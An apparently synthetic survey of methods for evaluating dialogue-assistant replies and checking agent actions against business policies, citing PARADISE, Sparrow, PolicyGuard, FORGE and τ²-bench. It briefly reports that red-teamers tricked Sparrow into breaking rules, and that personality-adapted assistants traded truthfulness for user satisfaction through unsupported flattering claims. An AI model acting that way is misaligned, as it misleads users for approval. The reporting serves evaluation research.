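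*On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) describes FED, a 2020 metric that scores a reply by computing how likely a conversational model is to follow it with certain prepared responses. If "I don't understand" is a likely response, for example, the reply is probably unclear. More recent methods prompt an LLM judge with a rubric. One rubric in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) runs from 0 for a reply that is "choppy or awkward" to 5 for one that flows naturally.

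That judge sees only the reply, which makes it harder for accuracy to influence the fluency score. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) also hides the source data from its fluency judge, but gives it the names in the data because they may appear in the text. A restaurant system could give its judge the names of the restaurants it covers.

All these scores are limited because few replies now fail them. Mendonça and colleagues asked three experts from their own laboratory to check 100 short English dialogues written by GPT-3.5, and none found a fluency problem. The LLM judges they tested were right about fluency in 97% to 100% of the dialogues, but a program that always answered "fluent" would have scored 100%. The judges did much worse on faults that the dialogues did contain, and their correlation with the experts was at most 0.27 on coherence and 0.43 on common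 sense.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, so fluency scores probably differ even less among English replies from current models. If every draft gets 5 out of 5 for fluency, the score adds the same amount to every total and can't change which draft ranks highest. A check that uses little compute is still worth having to catch severe failures, such as repeated text or a reply in the wrong language.

Fluency still varies a lot in languages with less training text, but LLM judges are less reliable there. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares models that write Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Native speakers' average ratings of the models ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the LLM judges' averages ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. The judges' scores had a correlation with native speakers' ratings of 0.46 on grammar but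 only 0.16 on the correctness of the Bashkir, which is too low to distinguish from chance. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) reports that a judge tended to score fluency higher than people did in several such languages.

A model can also write well in a language but be poor at judging it. In *M-GATE* (2026), models that translated competently performed close to chance at deciding whether a sentence was grammatical, and their usual error was to accept an ungrammatical sentence. Many of the test items contained mistakes that native speakers often make, so the test was harder than spotting garbled text. Still, a business that launches an assistant in a smaller language needs native speakers to check the assistant's replies.

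### Three meanings of usefulness

People call a reply useful if it gives the information asked for, helps get the task done, or leaves the user satisfied. A reply can do one of these without doing the others. A complete answer about a fully booked restaurant is informative but doesn't produce a booking, and a caller who does get a table may be annoyed at having to spell a name three times.

| Meaning | Typical measure | When the result is known | What a utility function can check in a draft |
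|---|---|---|---|
| The reply gives the information asked for | Inform rate | When the draft is ready | Whether each part of the question has an answer |
| The task gets done | Task success | At the end of the dialogue | Whether the draft takes a sensible next step |
| The user is satisfied | A rating, or the user's next message | After the user reads the reply | A prediction of the rating or reaction |

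Microsoft blurred these meanings in its human evaluation of LLM-Augmenter by asking crowdworkers which response "sounds more useful" and treating the answers as a measure of groundedness. The workers were not the travellers in the conversations, so they could judge only how useful a reply looked. Their agreement was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Information is the easiest of the three to score on one draft. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) lists inform rate among the standard automatic measures for these systems. For free text, an LLM can judge whether the reply gives the requested information correctly. In its separate test on Wikipedia questions, Microsoft used a cruder utility function that measured recall but not precision. This function rewards a reply for including more of the evidence, whether or not the user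 asked for it, so a reply that copies all the evidence gets a perfect score.

A reply can also address the question without giving the user anything to act on. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (Zhao and Jiang, 2026), which studies a sales assistant at ByteDance, gives the example of advice to observe for several days and then adjust a parameter "appropriately". This advice doesn't specify a target value or how the user would know when to adjust again. A rubric can check for these details.

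Task success depends on the whole dialogue. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, simulated 9,000 hotel and restaurant dialogues, with one language model playing the user and another the booking assistant. They counted a dialogue as successful if the assistant's final reservation request contained the correct required details, such as the date. They counted it as complete if the user ended it with a set closing phrase before it reached a limit on turns or database calls.

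About 90% of the dialogues were complete and 85% were successful. Some users ended the conversation without requesting a reservation. For the simulated extraverts, more dialogues were successful (82%) than complete (80%), presumably because some of them kept talking after making the booking. A system that treated a friendly goodbye as success would misjudge both the users who left without booking and those who booked but kept talking.

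The utility function scores a reply before the dialogue's outcome is known. If a guest asks for a table on Friday and the draft reply is "How many people are coming?", the booking has neither succeeded nor failed. The evaluator can check that the party size is missing and that the draft includes a request for it, which is evidence of progress but not of success. Even after the dialogue ends, its success or failure gives little indication of which reply was responsible.

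### PARADISE

Researchers had trouble weighing these qualities long before LLMs. In the 1990s, two telephone systems for Italian train times handled mishearing differently. Agent A asked the caller to confirm each detail ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"). Agent B included the details in its next question and relied on the caller to object if they were wrong. Agent A got more journeys right, but its dialogues were about twice as long. The researchers who compared them couldn't determine whether accuracy or brevity mattered more.

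In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' satisfaction ratings to set the weights. Their formula is

Performance = α*N*(κ) − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*N*(*c*ᵢ)

Here κ measures task success and each *c*ᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or of repairs (utterances spent correcting a misunderstanding). The weights are α and *w*ᵢ. The function *N* puts everything on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation:

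*N*(*x*) = (*x* − mean of *x*)/(standard deviation of *x*)

To measure success, the researchers give each test caller a scenario with known correct details, such as Torino, Milano, evening and 8 p.m. They then compare these with the details that the caller and the system actually exchanged. If *P*(*A*) is the share that match and *P*(*E*) is the share expected to match by chance, then

κ = (*P*(*A*) − *P*(*E*))/(1 − *P*(*E*))

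The correction for chance makes it possible to compare a system that distinguishes four cities with one that distinguishes four hundred.

The method then collects satisfaction ratings and fits the weights by linear regression, which finds the weighted sum that best predicts the ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrated it with made-up data for 16 callers. The regression gave

Performance = 0.40*N*(κ) − 0.78*N*(repairs)

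The number of utterances dropped out, partly because it rose and fell almost exactly with the number of repairs. In this invented example, the weight on repairs is nearly twice the weight on task success. Agent B therefore scores higher, 0.44 against −0.44, even though its callers completed fewer tasks correctly. With only 16 callers, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

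Once the weights are fixed, a developer can predict satisfaction without further surveys. The formula can also score part of a dialogue, such as the exchange that corrects the departure city, if the same weights hold for the parts as for the whole. Walker and colleagues thought this assumption plausible but said it needed testing. Scoring parts of a dialogue brings PARADISE closer to scoring a single reply, but calculating κ still requires the correct details, such as the caller's real destination, and a live system has no scenario card that gives them.

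They also warned against applying one system's weights to another, and later studies support this. *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues) applied the method to conversations between librarians and library users. Success and costs alone did not predict satisfaction well, but the number of times speakers overlapped during small talk helped, presumably because people who get on well tend to talk over each other.

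*Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) refitted PARADISE to conversations with an LLM. Programmers used a coding assistant to judge whether medical-records software met privacy requirements. They agreed with the assistant's answers 91% to 94% of the time, but those answers scored only 0.20 to 0.52 on measures of agreement with experts. For example, one requirement concerned procedures for creating passwords, and a programmer strongly agreed with the assistant's answer even though it cited code for resetting them.

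The researchers started with 21 possible predictors and removed the weakest one at a time. Three survived:

Satisfaction = −0.583*N*(words per response) − 0.485*N*(data-giving turns) + 0.422*N*(proactive turns)

Task success was the last predictor they removed, but with only 32 dialogues for 21 predictors, they could easily have missed a real effect. The second term is also ambiguous. They interpret it as a penalty for dumping information, but the number of data-giving turns was almost perfectly correlated with the number of turns (0.98), so users may instead have disliked long conversations.

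The gap between agreement and accuracy is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the regression. Users can't rate an answer higher for being correct if they can't check it. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues therefore warn developers against optimising an assistant to score well on their formula, because they expect this would make its wrong answers more convincing.

### Predicting satisfaction from one reply

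Newer estimators predict satisfaction from the text of the conversation. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Alibaba that uses a language model's internal values instead of asking the model to write a verdict. The method adds a favourable ending to one copy of the conversation and an unfavourable ending to another, runs both through the model and subtracts one set of internal values from the other. This cancels out much of what the two versions share, such as the topic. A small regression then turns the difference into a score from 1 to 5.

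On 700 conversations, its agreement with expert labels was 0.80 (Krippendorff's alpha), compared with 0.73 for a much larger LLM judge. A smaller version matched the judge at about a thirtieth of the cost. However, the experts were not the users, and they scored each conversation as a whole after it had ended.

The user's next message is more direct evidence. Zhao and Jiang used logged conversations to predict from each reply whether the user's reaction would show that the problem was resolved. They were right more than 75% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of resolved and unresolved cases. They left out ambiguous cases in which the user stopped responding, so the predictor may miss people who give up quietly.

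A logged reaction applies only to the reply the user saw. If the system revises that reply, nobody knows how the user would have reacted to the new version. A predictor trained on these reactions can still score the revision, but it may be less accurate than it was on the logged replies. Zhao and Jiang did not test whether replies revised with their predictor satisfied more users.

Satisfaction also differs from person to person. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators against the users' own ratings of individual replies. It used 6,474 replies to 90 people, mostly students, who chatted in Chinese to plan recipes, gifts, trips or courses of study. Ordinary LLM judges did poorly, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

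The team's own evaluator first uses the same person's ratings of replies in other kinds of task. It compares replies rated 3 with those rated 4 to find what makes a reply acceptable to that person, and replies rated 4 with those rated 5 to find what makes one excellent. An LLM judge then scores the new reply by these standards. This raised the correlation to 0.37.

Much of the gain may come from learning how generously each person rates, since a simpler method that reused the user's past ratings of similar turns reached 0.35. Knowing this doesn't help a revision loop, which chooses between two drafts for the same user. The full evaluator was better at finding replies that users disliked, with an F1 of 0.37 against 0.24. At that level, it would still miss many complaints and cause many needless redrafts.

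A final adjustment also improves the reported figures by ranking all of a user's replies in one kind of task against each other before assigning scores. A live system can't do this because the later replies don't exist yet. In a 20-user test, F1 for disliked replies was 0.35 without the adjustment and 0.41 with it. All these evaluators used a small model, and GPT-5.4-mini did only slightly better, at 0.42.

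### Counting true and false claims

An empty reply contains no false claim, so it passes any test that only looks for unsupported ones. Average accuracy has a similar flaw, since a reply with one true claim scores the same as a reply with a thousand. Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, use a score that depends on how much the reply asserts. It adds 1 for each true claim and subtracts λ for each false one:

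*U* = (true claims) − λ(false claims)

Suppose a reply makes *N* claims and a share *p* of them are true. Then

*U* = *pN* − λ(1 − *p*)*N*

The reply breaks even when *U* = 0, which gives *p* = λ(1 − *p*), and so

*p* = λ/(1 + λ)

If λ = 4, the break-even accuracy is 4/5, or 80%. A reply that is less accurate scores worse than saying nothing.

| Reply | True claims | False claims | Accuracy | *U* with λ = 4 |
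|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, or "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| One safe claim | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Five claims | 4 | 1 | 80% | 0 |
| Ten claims, one false | 9 | 1 | 90% | 5 |
| Ten claims, three false | 7 | 3 | 70% | −5 |

The same threshold applies to a single claim. If the system estimates that a claim has probability *p* of being true, including it adds *p* − 4(1 − *p*) to the expected score, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. A designer can also choose λ from the accuracy the business needs. A target of 50% gives λ = 1, and a target of 95% gives λ = 19.

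Piché and colleagues used this score to train small models to write biographies and accounts of historical events without looking anything up. The models made fewer but more accurate claims when the target was higher, although Llama 2 estimated its own accuracy poorly when the target was above 70%.

Extra facts are usually welcome in a biography but less so in customer service. Yet the formula gives a hotel assistant 10 for answering a question about breakfast and adding nine true facts about the pool and the car park, and only 1 for the direct answer. It also applies the same penalty λ to a wrong price as to a wrong wall colour. A designer could count only the claims that bear on the question and penalise errors more heavily when they would cost the guest money. An unnecessary "I don't know" also needs a penalty, since it scores 0 even when the answer is in the evidence.

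Errors by the claim checker can also make the formula fail. With λ = 4 and the 18.1% rate of wrong rejections from Hobbs and Hinson's checker, a supported claim would earn an average of 0.819 − 4 × 0.181 = 0.095 instead of 1. A correct answer would then score barely higher than silence. Until checkers improve, most of the penalties from a large λ will result from checker errors.

### When the more satisfying reply is less truthful

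Satisfaction and truthfulness can conflict. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues gave each simulated user a personality trait, such as extraversion or disagreeableness, and ran the booking assistant in three conditions. In *Neutral*, the assistant had no information about personality. In *Try*, its prompt told it to adapt to the user's behaviour, and in *Oracle* the prompt also named the trait. Two LLM judges then scored the dialogues and chose which of two matched assistants would probably have satisfied the user more.

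| | Neutral | Try | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, wins and losses against Neutral | | 60% to 35% | 57% to 39% |
| Truthfulness, 1 to 5 | 4.71 | 4.61 | 4.54 |
| Requested information given, 1 to 5 | 4.64 | 4.72 | 4.69 |
| User's requirements met, 1 to 5 | 4.41 | 4.53 | 4.49 |

Both drops in truthfulness were statistically significant, as were Try's gains in information and in meeting requirements. Oracle's gains on those two measures were not. At least in Try, then, adapting to the user was more than flattery, because the assistant also did its job slightly better.

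The average drops are small, but they were larger for some groups of users. With users who were high in openness, Oracle won on satisfaction by 82% to 17%, while truthfulness fell from 4.56 to 3.95. With extraverts, it won by 73% to 26%, and truthfulness fell from 4.52 to 3.93. The truthfulness judges penalised any specific claim that had no basis in the dialogue or the database. For example, telling a sociable guest that the staff are wonderful may please the guest, but a database of prices and locations can't support the claim.

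Adapted replies weren't always preferred, either. With disagreeable users, Oracle lost to Neutral by 68% to 32%, mainly because two of the three models copied the user's hostility. Try still won with these users, by 55% to 44%.

No real guest took part in these dialogues, although human annotators who compared 175 of the pairs broadly agreed with the satisfaction judges. Real guests might become less satisfied when they arrive and discover that a claim was false, and a rating taken at the end of the conversation would miss that.

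### Combining the scores

Suppose a guest asks whether breakfast is included and when it starts. The hotel's records confirm that it is included and that it starts at 7:00 on weekdays. The evaluators score three drafts from 0 to 1:

| Draft | Groundedness | Usefulness | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Breakfast is included." | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| B: "It's included and starts at 7:00 on weekdays, with fresh pastries from our own bakery." | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
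| C: "It's included and starts at about 7:00." | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, it picks draft B. If *w* is the weight on groundedness and 1 − *w* is the weight on usefulness, draft C overtakes B when *w* passes 0.55, and A overtakes C when *w* passes 0.89. The result depends heavily on *w*, and few designers could justify its value to two decimal places.

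A *hard minimum* rejects any draft that scores too low on a particular quality. With a minimum of 0.9 for groundedness, B fails however useful it seems, and C wins as the most useful of the rest. A *fixed priority* compares drafts on the most important quality first and uses the next most important only to break ties. If groundedness comes first, A wins.

For LLM-Augmenter, Microsoft proposed combining the outputs of several utility functions into a single score with a weighted sum, whose weights the system would learn along with the rest of the policy. But Microsoft's experiments used only one utility function at a time, so they don't show how well this works. Learned weights also depend on the reward used to train them. With KF1 as the reward, as in Microsoft's policy training, they would favour word overlap. Weights fitted to satisfaction could neglect correctness, as in the coding-assistant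 study.

A sum also assumes that the value of each quality doesn't depend on the others. Walker and colleagues made this assumption for task success and dialogue costs, and noted that new data might require terms that combine factors. The assumption is a poor one for groundedness and usefulness, because an exact breakfast time is useful only if it is right. A high usefulness score shouldn't make up for an invented time.

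More flexible models can learn such interactions. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) fitted a model based on decision trees to human judgments, combining several measures of faithfulness into one score. This score matched human judgments better than the separate measures did in every area they tested. But all the measures assess faithfulness, and many compare the reply with a known correct answer. The study is therefore stronger evidence for combining several groundedness checkers than for trading groundedness against usefulness.

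Hard minimums have drawbacks too. Each one adds another chance to reject a good draft, as each check does when a reply is checked claim by claim. Scores just above and just below a minimum are also treated very differently, even if the difference is only noise. But unlike a low total, a failed minimum shows which quality needs work.

Fixed priority suits measures that often tie. Zhao and Jiang describe a version for choosing between sets of instructions for their predictor. The system compares accuracy first, and if two sets are equally accurate, it keeps the new one only if it lowers the business cost of errors. Groundedness scores with several decimal places almost never tie, so usefulness would almost never affect the choice. Draft A would beat C even if C scored 0.999 for groundedness. Rounding the scores into a few bands would help, but the edges of the bands would then act like hard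 minimums.

Most booking and customer-service systems would do well to reject drafts that fall below a minimum groundedness score and rank the rest by a weighted sum of their scores. The designer can set the minimum according to the harm a false reply would do, and adjust the weights using ratings from the system's users. For English replies, a low minimum for fluency is enough. If every draft fails, the system can request another or offer to transfer the guest to reception.

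## Checking replies and actions against business rules

A reply can be true, well written and useful and still break a company's rules. An airline's assistant might quote an accurate price for changing a ticket that the airline doesn't let anyone change. Businesses check drafts against their own rules, which range from a one-line test of a price to a policy several pages long. Many assistants can now also change bookings and issue refunds. The business has to check these actions before they take effect, because rewriting the reply can't undo them.

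### What a rule check reads and returns

The simplest rule check is a few lines of code. Suppose a hotel's assistant drafts the reply "A double room on Friday costs $120." A program can compare the amount in the draft with Friday's rate in the database. If the database lists $140, the check fails, and the program can include the correct price in its feedback. Another program might check that the user has given an arrival date before the assistant offers a room. It can do this using the details the system has collected so far, without analyzing the draft's wording.

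A check sometimes lacks the information it needs. For example, the price check can't look up a rate if the user hasn't named a date. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking a model's work in progress, each check can return true, false or unknown. A check that returns false also returns feedback text.

The designer must decide what happens when a fact is missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that translates company policies into code, uses two types of rule. A prohibition blocks an action while a condition holds, such as the ticket being basic economy. A precondition blocks an action until a condition holds, such as the customer having confirmed. If the system has no record of the fact, a prohibition lets the action through and a precondition blocks it. NOMOS therefore favors preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorization.

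### Sparrow's learned rules

Some rules can't be checked with a lookup, because no database lists every insulting sentence. DeepMind's Sparrow was an early system that scored replies against such rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* describes how Sparrow's developers split good dialogue into plain-language rules, such as not making threats, asked raters about each rule separately, and trained Sparrow's rule model on the answers.

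Sparrow ranked its eight drafts by combining the rule model's estimates with its preference scores, so a draft that people would like could still rank below one that was less likely to break a rule. But ranking always puts one draft first, even if all eight are bad. The rule model also writes no feedback text, so it can't help the generator write a better draft.

Google DeepMind (2022) reported that people who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules succeeded 8% of the time, about a third of the rate for the original dialogue model. It had also used the rule scores as rewards in training, so the lower rate can't be credited to ranking alone.

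Sparrow's rule model checks replies against rules, but it is a model-based utility function under LLM-Augmenter's definitions because it learned from human judgments. Its probabilities suit vague rules, but the designer must decide how much risk to accept. LLM-Augmenter's rule-based functions are programmed, but Microsoft's experiments didn't test any business rules, so they don't show how well such functions check them.

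### How PolicyGuard checks an action

Company policies contain both precise rules and rules that depend on the conversation. τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a 167-line policy for a fictional airline. One rule limits a booking to five passengers, which a program can check by counting names. Another requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it, which can be checked only against the conversation. Kang and colleagues, who built PolicyGuard, divided the policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 depended on the conversation or on information the agent should have looked up first.

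PolicyGuard uses an LLM judge, called a verifier, to check all of these requirements. Before the service opens, a language model reads the policy and writes a checklist for each type of action that changes a record. Another model call compares the checklists with the policy and corrects any errors in them. The checklist for booking a flight includes obtaining the customer's ID, showing search results, offering travel insurance and getting confirmation after a full summary.

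During a conversation, the check works as follows.

1. The agent proposes an action. If the action only looks up information, it runs without a check.
2. If the action would change a record, PolicyGuard holds it. The verifier receives the proposed action, the policy, the relevant checklist and the conversation, including the results of earlier lookups.
3. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met. Its instructions tell it to trust only facts that a lookup has confirmed, so a customer's claim to be a gold member doesn't count until the agent has opened the customer's record.
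4. The verifier passes or blocks the action. If it passes, the airline's system carries it out.
5. If the verifier blocks the action, the records stay unchanged and the agent receives one to three sentences on what is wrong and what to do next. For example, the message might tell the agent to offer insurance, summarize the booking and ask for confirmation. The agent can then propose the action again.

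An unmet checklist item doesn't automatically block the action, because the policy may not require that item in the situation. Kang and colleagues also tested a stricter version that had no policy text and blocked an action if any item was unmet. With GPT 5.4, this version blocked 60% of proposed changes, up from 44%, and the agent's success rate on tasks that required a change fell from 44% to 29%.

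Keeping the policy text also limits the damage from errors in the checklist. When Kang and colleagues compared the checklist with the policy, they found that it covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly, covered eight partly and omitted one. The omitted rule forbids changing cabin class after the customer has flown any part of the trip. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy, and the checklist repeatedly gave one free-baggage allowance as three bags instead of four.

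### Results on τ²-bench

In τ²-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent tries to help while following a policy. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the conversation passes checks on its content. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the agent should refuse the request, and in the other 26 it should make a change after completing the required steps.

Kang and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as solved only if all four runs succeeded. This measure is demanding because an agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent run would succeed in all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

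PolicyGuard was compared with an agent that had no check and with ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a policy into Python code. In each PolicyGuard test, one model served as both agent and verifier.

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Refusal tasks, no check to PolicyGuard | Change tasks, no check to PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 75% to 100% | 19% to 19% |
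| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 96% to 100% | 50% to 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 75% to 100% | 23% to 23% |

Most of the gain came from refusals. Across the three agents, runs with PolicyGuard solved 13 refusal tasks that the unchecked runs had failed, and failed none that the unchecked runs had solved. On tasks that required a change, they solved seven that had been failed and failed five that had been solved, a difference that could easily be chance.

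Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain of six percentage points amounts to three of the 50 tasks. The gain pooled across the three agents is statistically significant (*p* = 0.003), but the test treats the agents' results on the same 50 tasks as independent.

PolicyGuard made little difference in the other two parts of τ²-bench, which have 114 tasks each. GPT 5.4's score rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom, a gain of one task in each.

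An agent can also check its own actions without a separate verifier. Kang and colleagues tested this by returning each proposed change to GPT 5.4 for a second look, along with the policy and the checklist. The agent solved 50% of the airline tasks this way, compared with 46% without a check and 58% with the verifier. The verifier was the same model, so separating the check seems to help even without a different model. But the eight-point difference between self-checking and the verifier is only four tasks, and the comparison covers one model and one way of asking for a self-check.

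The content of the feedback may also affect how long conversations run. ToolGuard returns a fixed error message when an action fails. On tasks that required a change, it added 3.9 to 5.8 turns to conversations that otherwise averaged 18 to 23, while PolicyGuard added 1.7 to 3.8. Kang and colleagues conclude that fixed messages lead agents to retry blindly, whereas a message that names the missing step usually lets them correct the problem in one turn. However, ToolGuard also blocked 71% to 79% of proposed changes, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard, and more blocks would lengthen conversations whatever the messages contained.

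PolicyGuard's verifier sometimes applies the rules too literally. In one task, a customer replied, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." The Gemini verifier rejected this because it wasn't the single word "yes". Gemini succeeded in all four runs of this task without a check, but in only one with PolicyGuard. The verifier can also accept false claims. In another task, the Sonnet verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 charge. The airline's system then refused the payment because the balance was too low.

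The checks also add 13 to 45 seconds to the average task, depending on the model. Replacing the GPT 5.4 verifier with the smaller GPT 5.4-mini cut the median time for a passed check from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds, but the share of tasks solved fell from 58% to 52%.

GPT-4.1 played all the customers, and every conversation was in English. The results don't show how well PolicyGuard would handle real customers, who may confirm less clearly, change their minds halfway through or give up when the agent asks for the same thing twice.

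### Why the check needs the conversation

Suppose an agent proposes to book a particular flight for a customer and charge it to a particular card. The booking is right if the customer has confirmed the details and wrong otherwise. The proposed action is identical in both cases, so a check that uses only the action must return the same result for both and will be wrong in one.

Kang and colleagues put this argument in mathematical form. Let *A* be the proposed action, *H* the history of the conversation and earlier lookups, and *Y* a variable that is 1 if the action complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the action complies, given both the action and the history, is *p*(*H*, *A*). A check without the history can only return a score *g*(*A*). If the penalty is the squared error, (*Y* − *g*(*A*))², the lowest average penalty it can achieve is

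E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the uncertainty added by leaving out the history, which is high when the same action is often correct after one history and incorrect after another.

Take the simplest case, in which the customer has confirmed half the time and hasn't the other half. If the check gives the booking a score of *g*, its average squared error is

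½(1 − *g*)² + ½*g*² = (*g* − ½)² + ¼

Without the history, the lowest possible error is 0.25, at *g* = ½. A check that reads the history can score the confirmed booking 1 and the unconfirmed one 0, so its error is 0. Any check that must pass or block the booking without the history will be wrong half the time.

The error is lower if the agent rarely skips confirmation. If it gets confirmation before 90% of its bookings, the best score is 0.9 and the error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Passing every booking would then be right 90% of the time, but it would catch none of the unconfirmed ones.

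Kang and colleagues tested a version of PolicyGuard that had the policy but no checklist, with and without the customer's and agent's messages in the verifier's input. In runs that required a change, the agent succeeded 26% of the time when the verifier could read the messages, but failed all 104 runs when it couldn't. Without the messages, the verifier couldn't tell whether the customer had confirmed the change, so it couldn't separate permitted changes from forbidden ones.

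The argument applies to any check that lacks the conversation history, but it doesn't show that the check has to be a language model, since ordinary code can also record that a customer has confirmed. It is unclear how far the argument explains ToolGuard's results, because two papers by the same team describe ToolGuard differently. *PolicyGuard* describes its code as having no access to the conversation, while the later *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes it as able to use the conversation history.

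### Rules compiled into code

Code that checks a policy runs almost instantly and always gives the same verdict on the same facts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which stores rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. One of its airline rules blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer has asked for bags. FORGE guarantees that an action its rules forbid will never run, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the facts it receives are accurate.

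This guarantee covers the rules as coded, which may differ from the policy as written. FORGE can use a language model to translate the policy, and Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may omit a clause, invent one or get a condition wrong. The facts the rules rely on can also be wrong, because some depend on what the customer meant. According to Kang and colleagues, FORGE's published airline rules search the messages for keywords. A search for "bag" or "luggage" would miss a customer who writes "I'm bringing my skis", and FORGE would then block a booking that includes the bag the customer wants.

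FORGE still improved results on average. Across three agents, the share of airline tasks solved in all four runs rose from 58.0% to 67.3%, and the retail share rose from 71.9% to 74.6%. GPT-5.2 gained most, rising from 34% to 62% on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 68%. The median decision took less than a millisecond. The PolicyGuard tests used different agents, so the scores don't show which system is better.

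Yu and colleagues measured how often translating a policy into rules produces errors. NOMOS uses a language model to turn each clause of a policy into candidate rules, with conditions chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary code then checks for rules that can't work as written. It found such defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for retail, and repaired or rejected them.

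One retail clause requires the agent to verify the customer's identity at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every action before verification, including the lookups by email or name that verify identity, so no conversation could have got past that step. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting those lookups.

Other errors produce rules that run but have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time agents should send them. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. This test needs no language model, but it does need recordings in which the agent used the action correctly.

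After these checks, NOMOS had ten rules for the airline and five for retail. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. For an agent based on a small open-weight model, the share of changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline agent also made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but its average success rate rose from 39% to 48%. In retail, the agent made almost as many changes as before, and its success rate fell from 52% to 50%. Neither difference in success rate was statistically significant.

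NOMOS's compiled rules omitted two clauses of the policy, and 21 of the 40 violations that remained in retail broke one of them. One clause limits where the agent can send a refund, and the other prevents a customer from exchanging an item for the same item.

Translating a policy into rules can also require a choice that the policy leaves open. If a customer says "yes" to a list of three changes, the policy may not specify whether the agent can make all three or must ask again before each one. The handwritten rules required a new confirmation each time. When Yu and colleagues let one "yes" cover the whole list, the unchecked airline agent's violation rate fell from 66.3% to 36.8%, although its behavior was the same.

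Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged a sample of 160 changes, chosen to include many violations. It disagreed with the handwritten rules on 77. In 30 of these cases, the records showed Claude had a fact wrong. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for the airline's 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 disagreements were about how to interpret the confirmation rule, and in three the handwritten rules had missed a violation. Code is the better choice for checking dates and amounts, but the company has to decide what the confirmation rule means before anyone can check it reliably.

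In one version of Bhat and colleagues' interwhen, a language model writes a formal statement of the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then writes the checking code and a proof that the code matches the statement. A person only has to compare the formal statement with the original policy instead of reviewing the checking code. The proof doesn't rule out errors in the code's inputs, which a language model may have to extract from the agent's work. With interwhen, the average success rate of Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, rose from 32% to 87% on telecom tasks. That test used τ²-bench's solo mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and so doesn't have to interpret what a customer says.

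### Missed steps and spoken promises

PolicyGuard checks an action only when the agent is about to change a record, which can be too late. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the agent often has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and then verify that the fix worked. The agent may do all this without changing a record, in which case PolicyGuard checks nothing.

PolicyGuide, from the same team, instead turns the policy into a flowchart. After each customer message, before the agent responds, a verifier finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and tells the agent what to do next. With GPT 5.4, the share of telecom tasks solved in all four runs rose from 19% to 61%. The gains over PolicyGuard were much smaller on airline tasks (58% to 62%) and retail tasks (60.5% to 61.4%).

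The flowchart and the separate verifier both seem necessary. On 40 telecom tasks, GPT 5.4 alone solved 25%. It solved 32.5% with the flowchart in its prompt, and 35% with a verifier that had the policy text but no flowchart. With both the flowchart and a verifier, it solved 67.5%.

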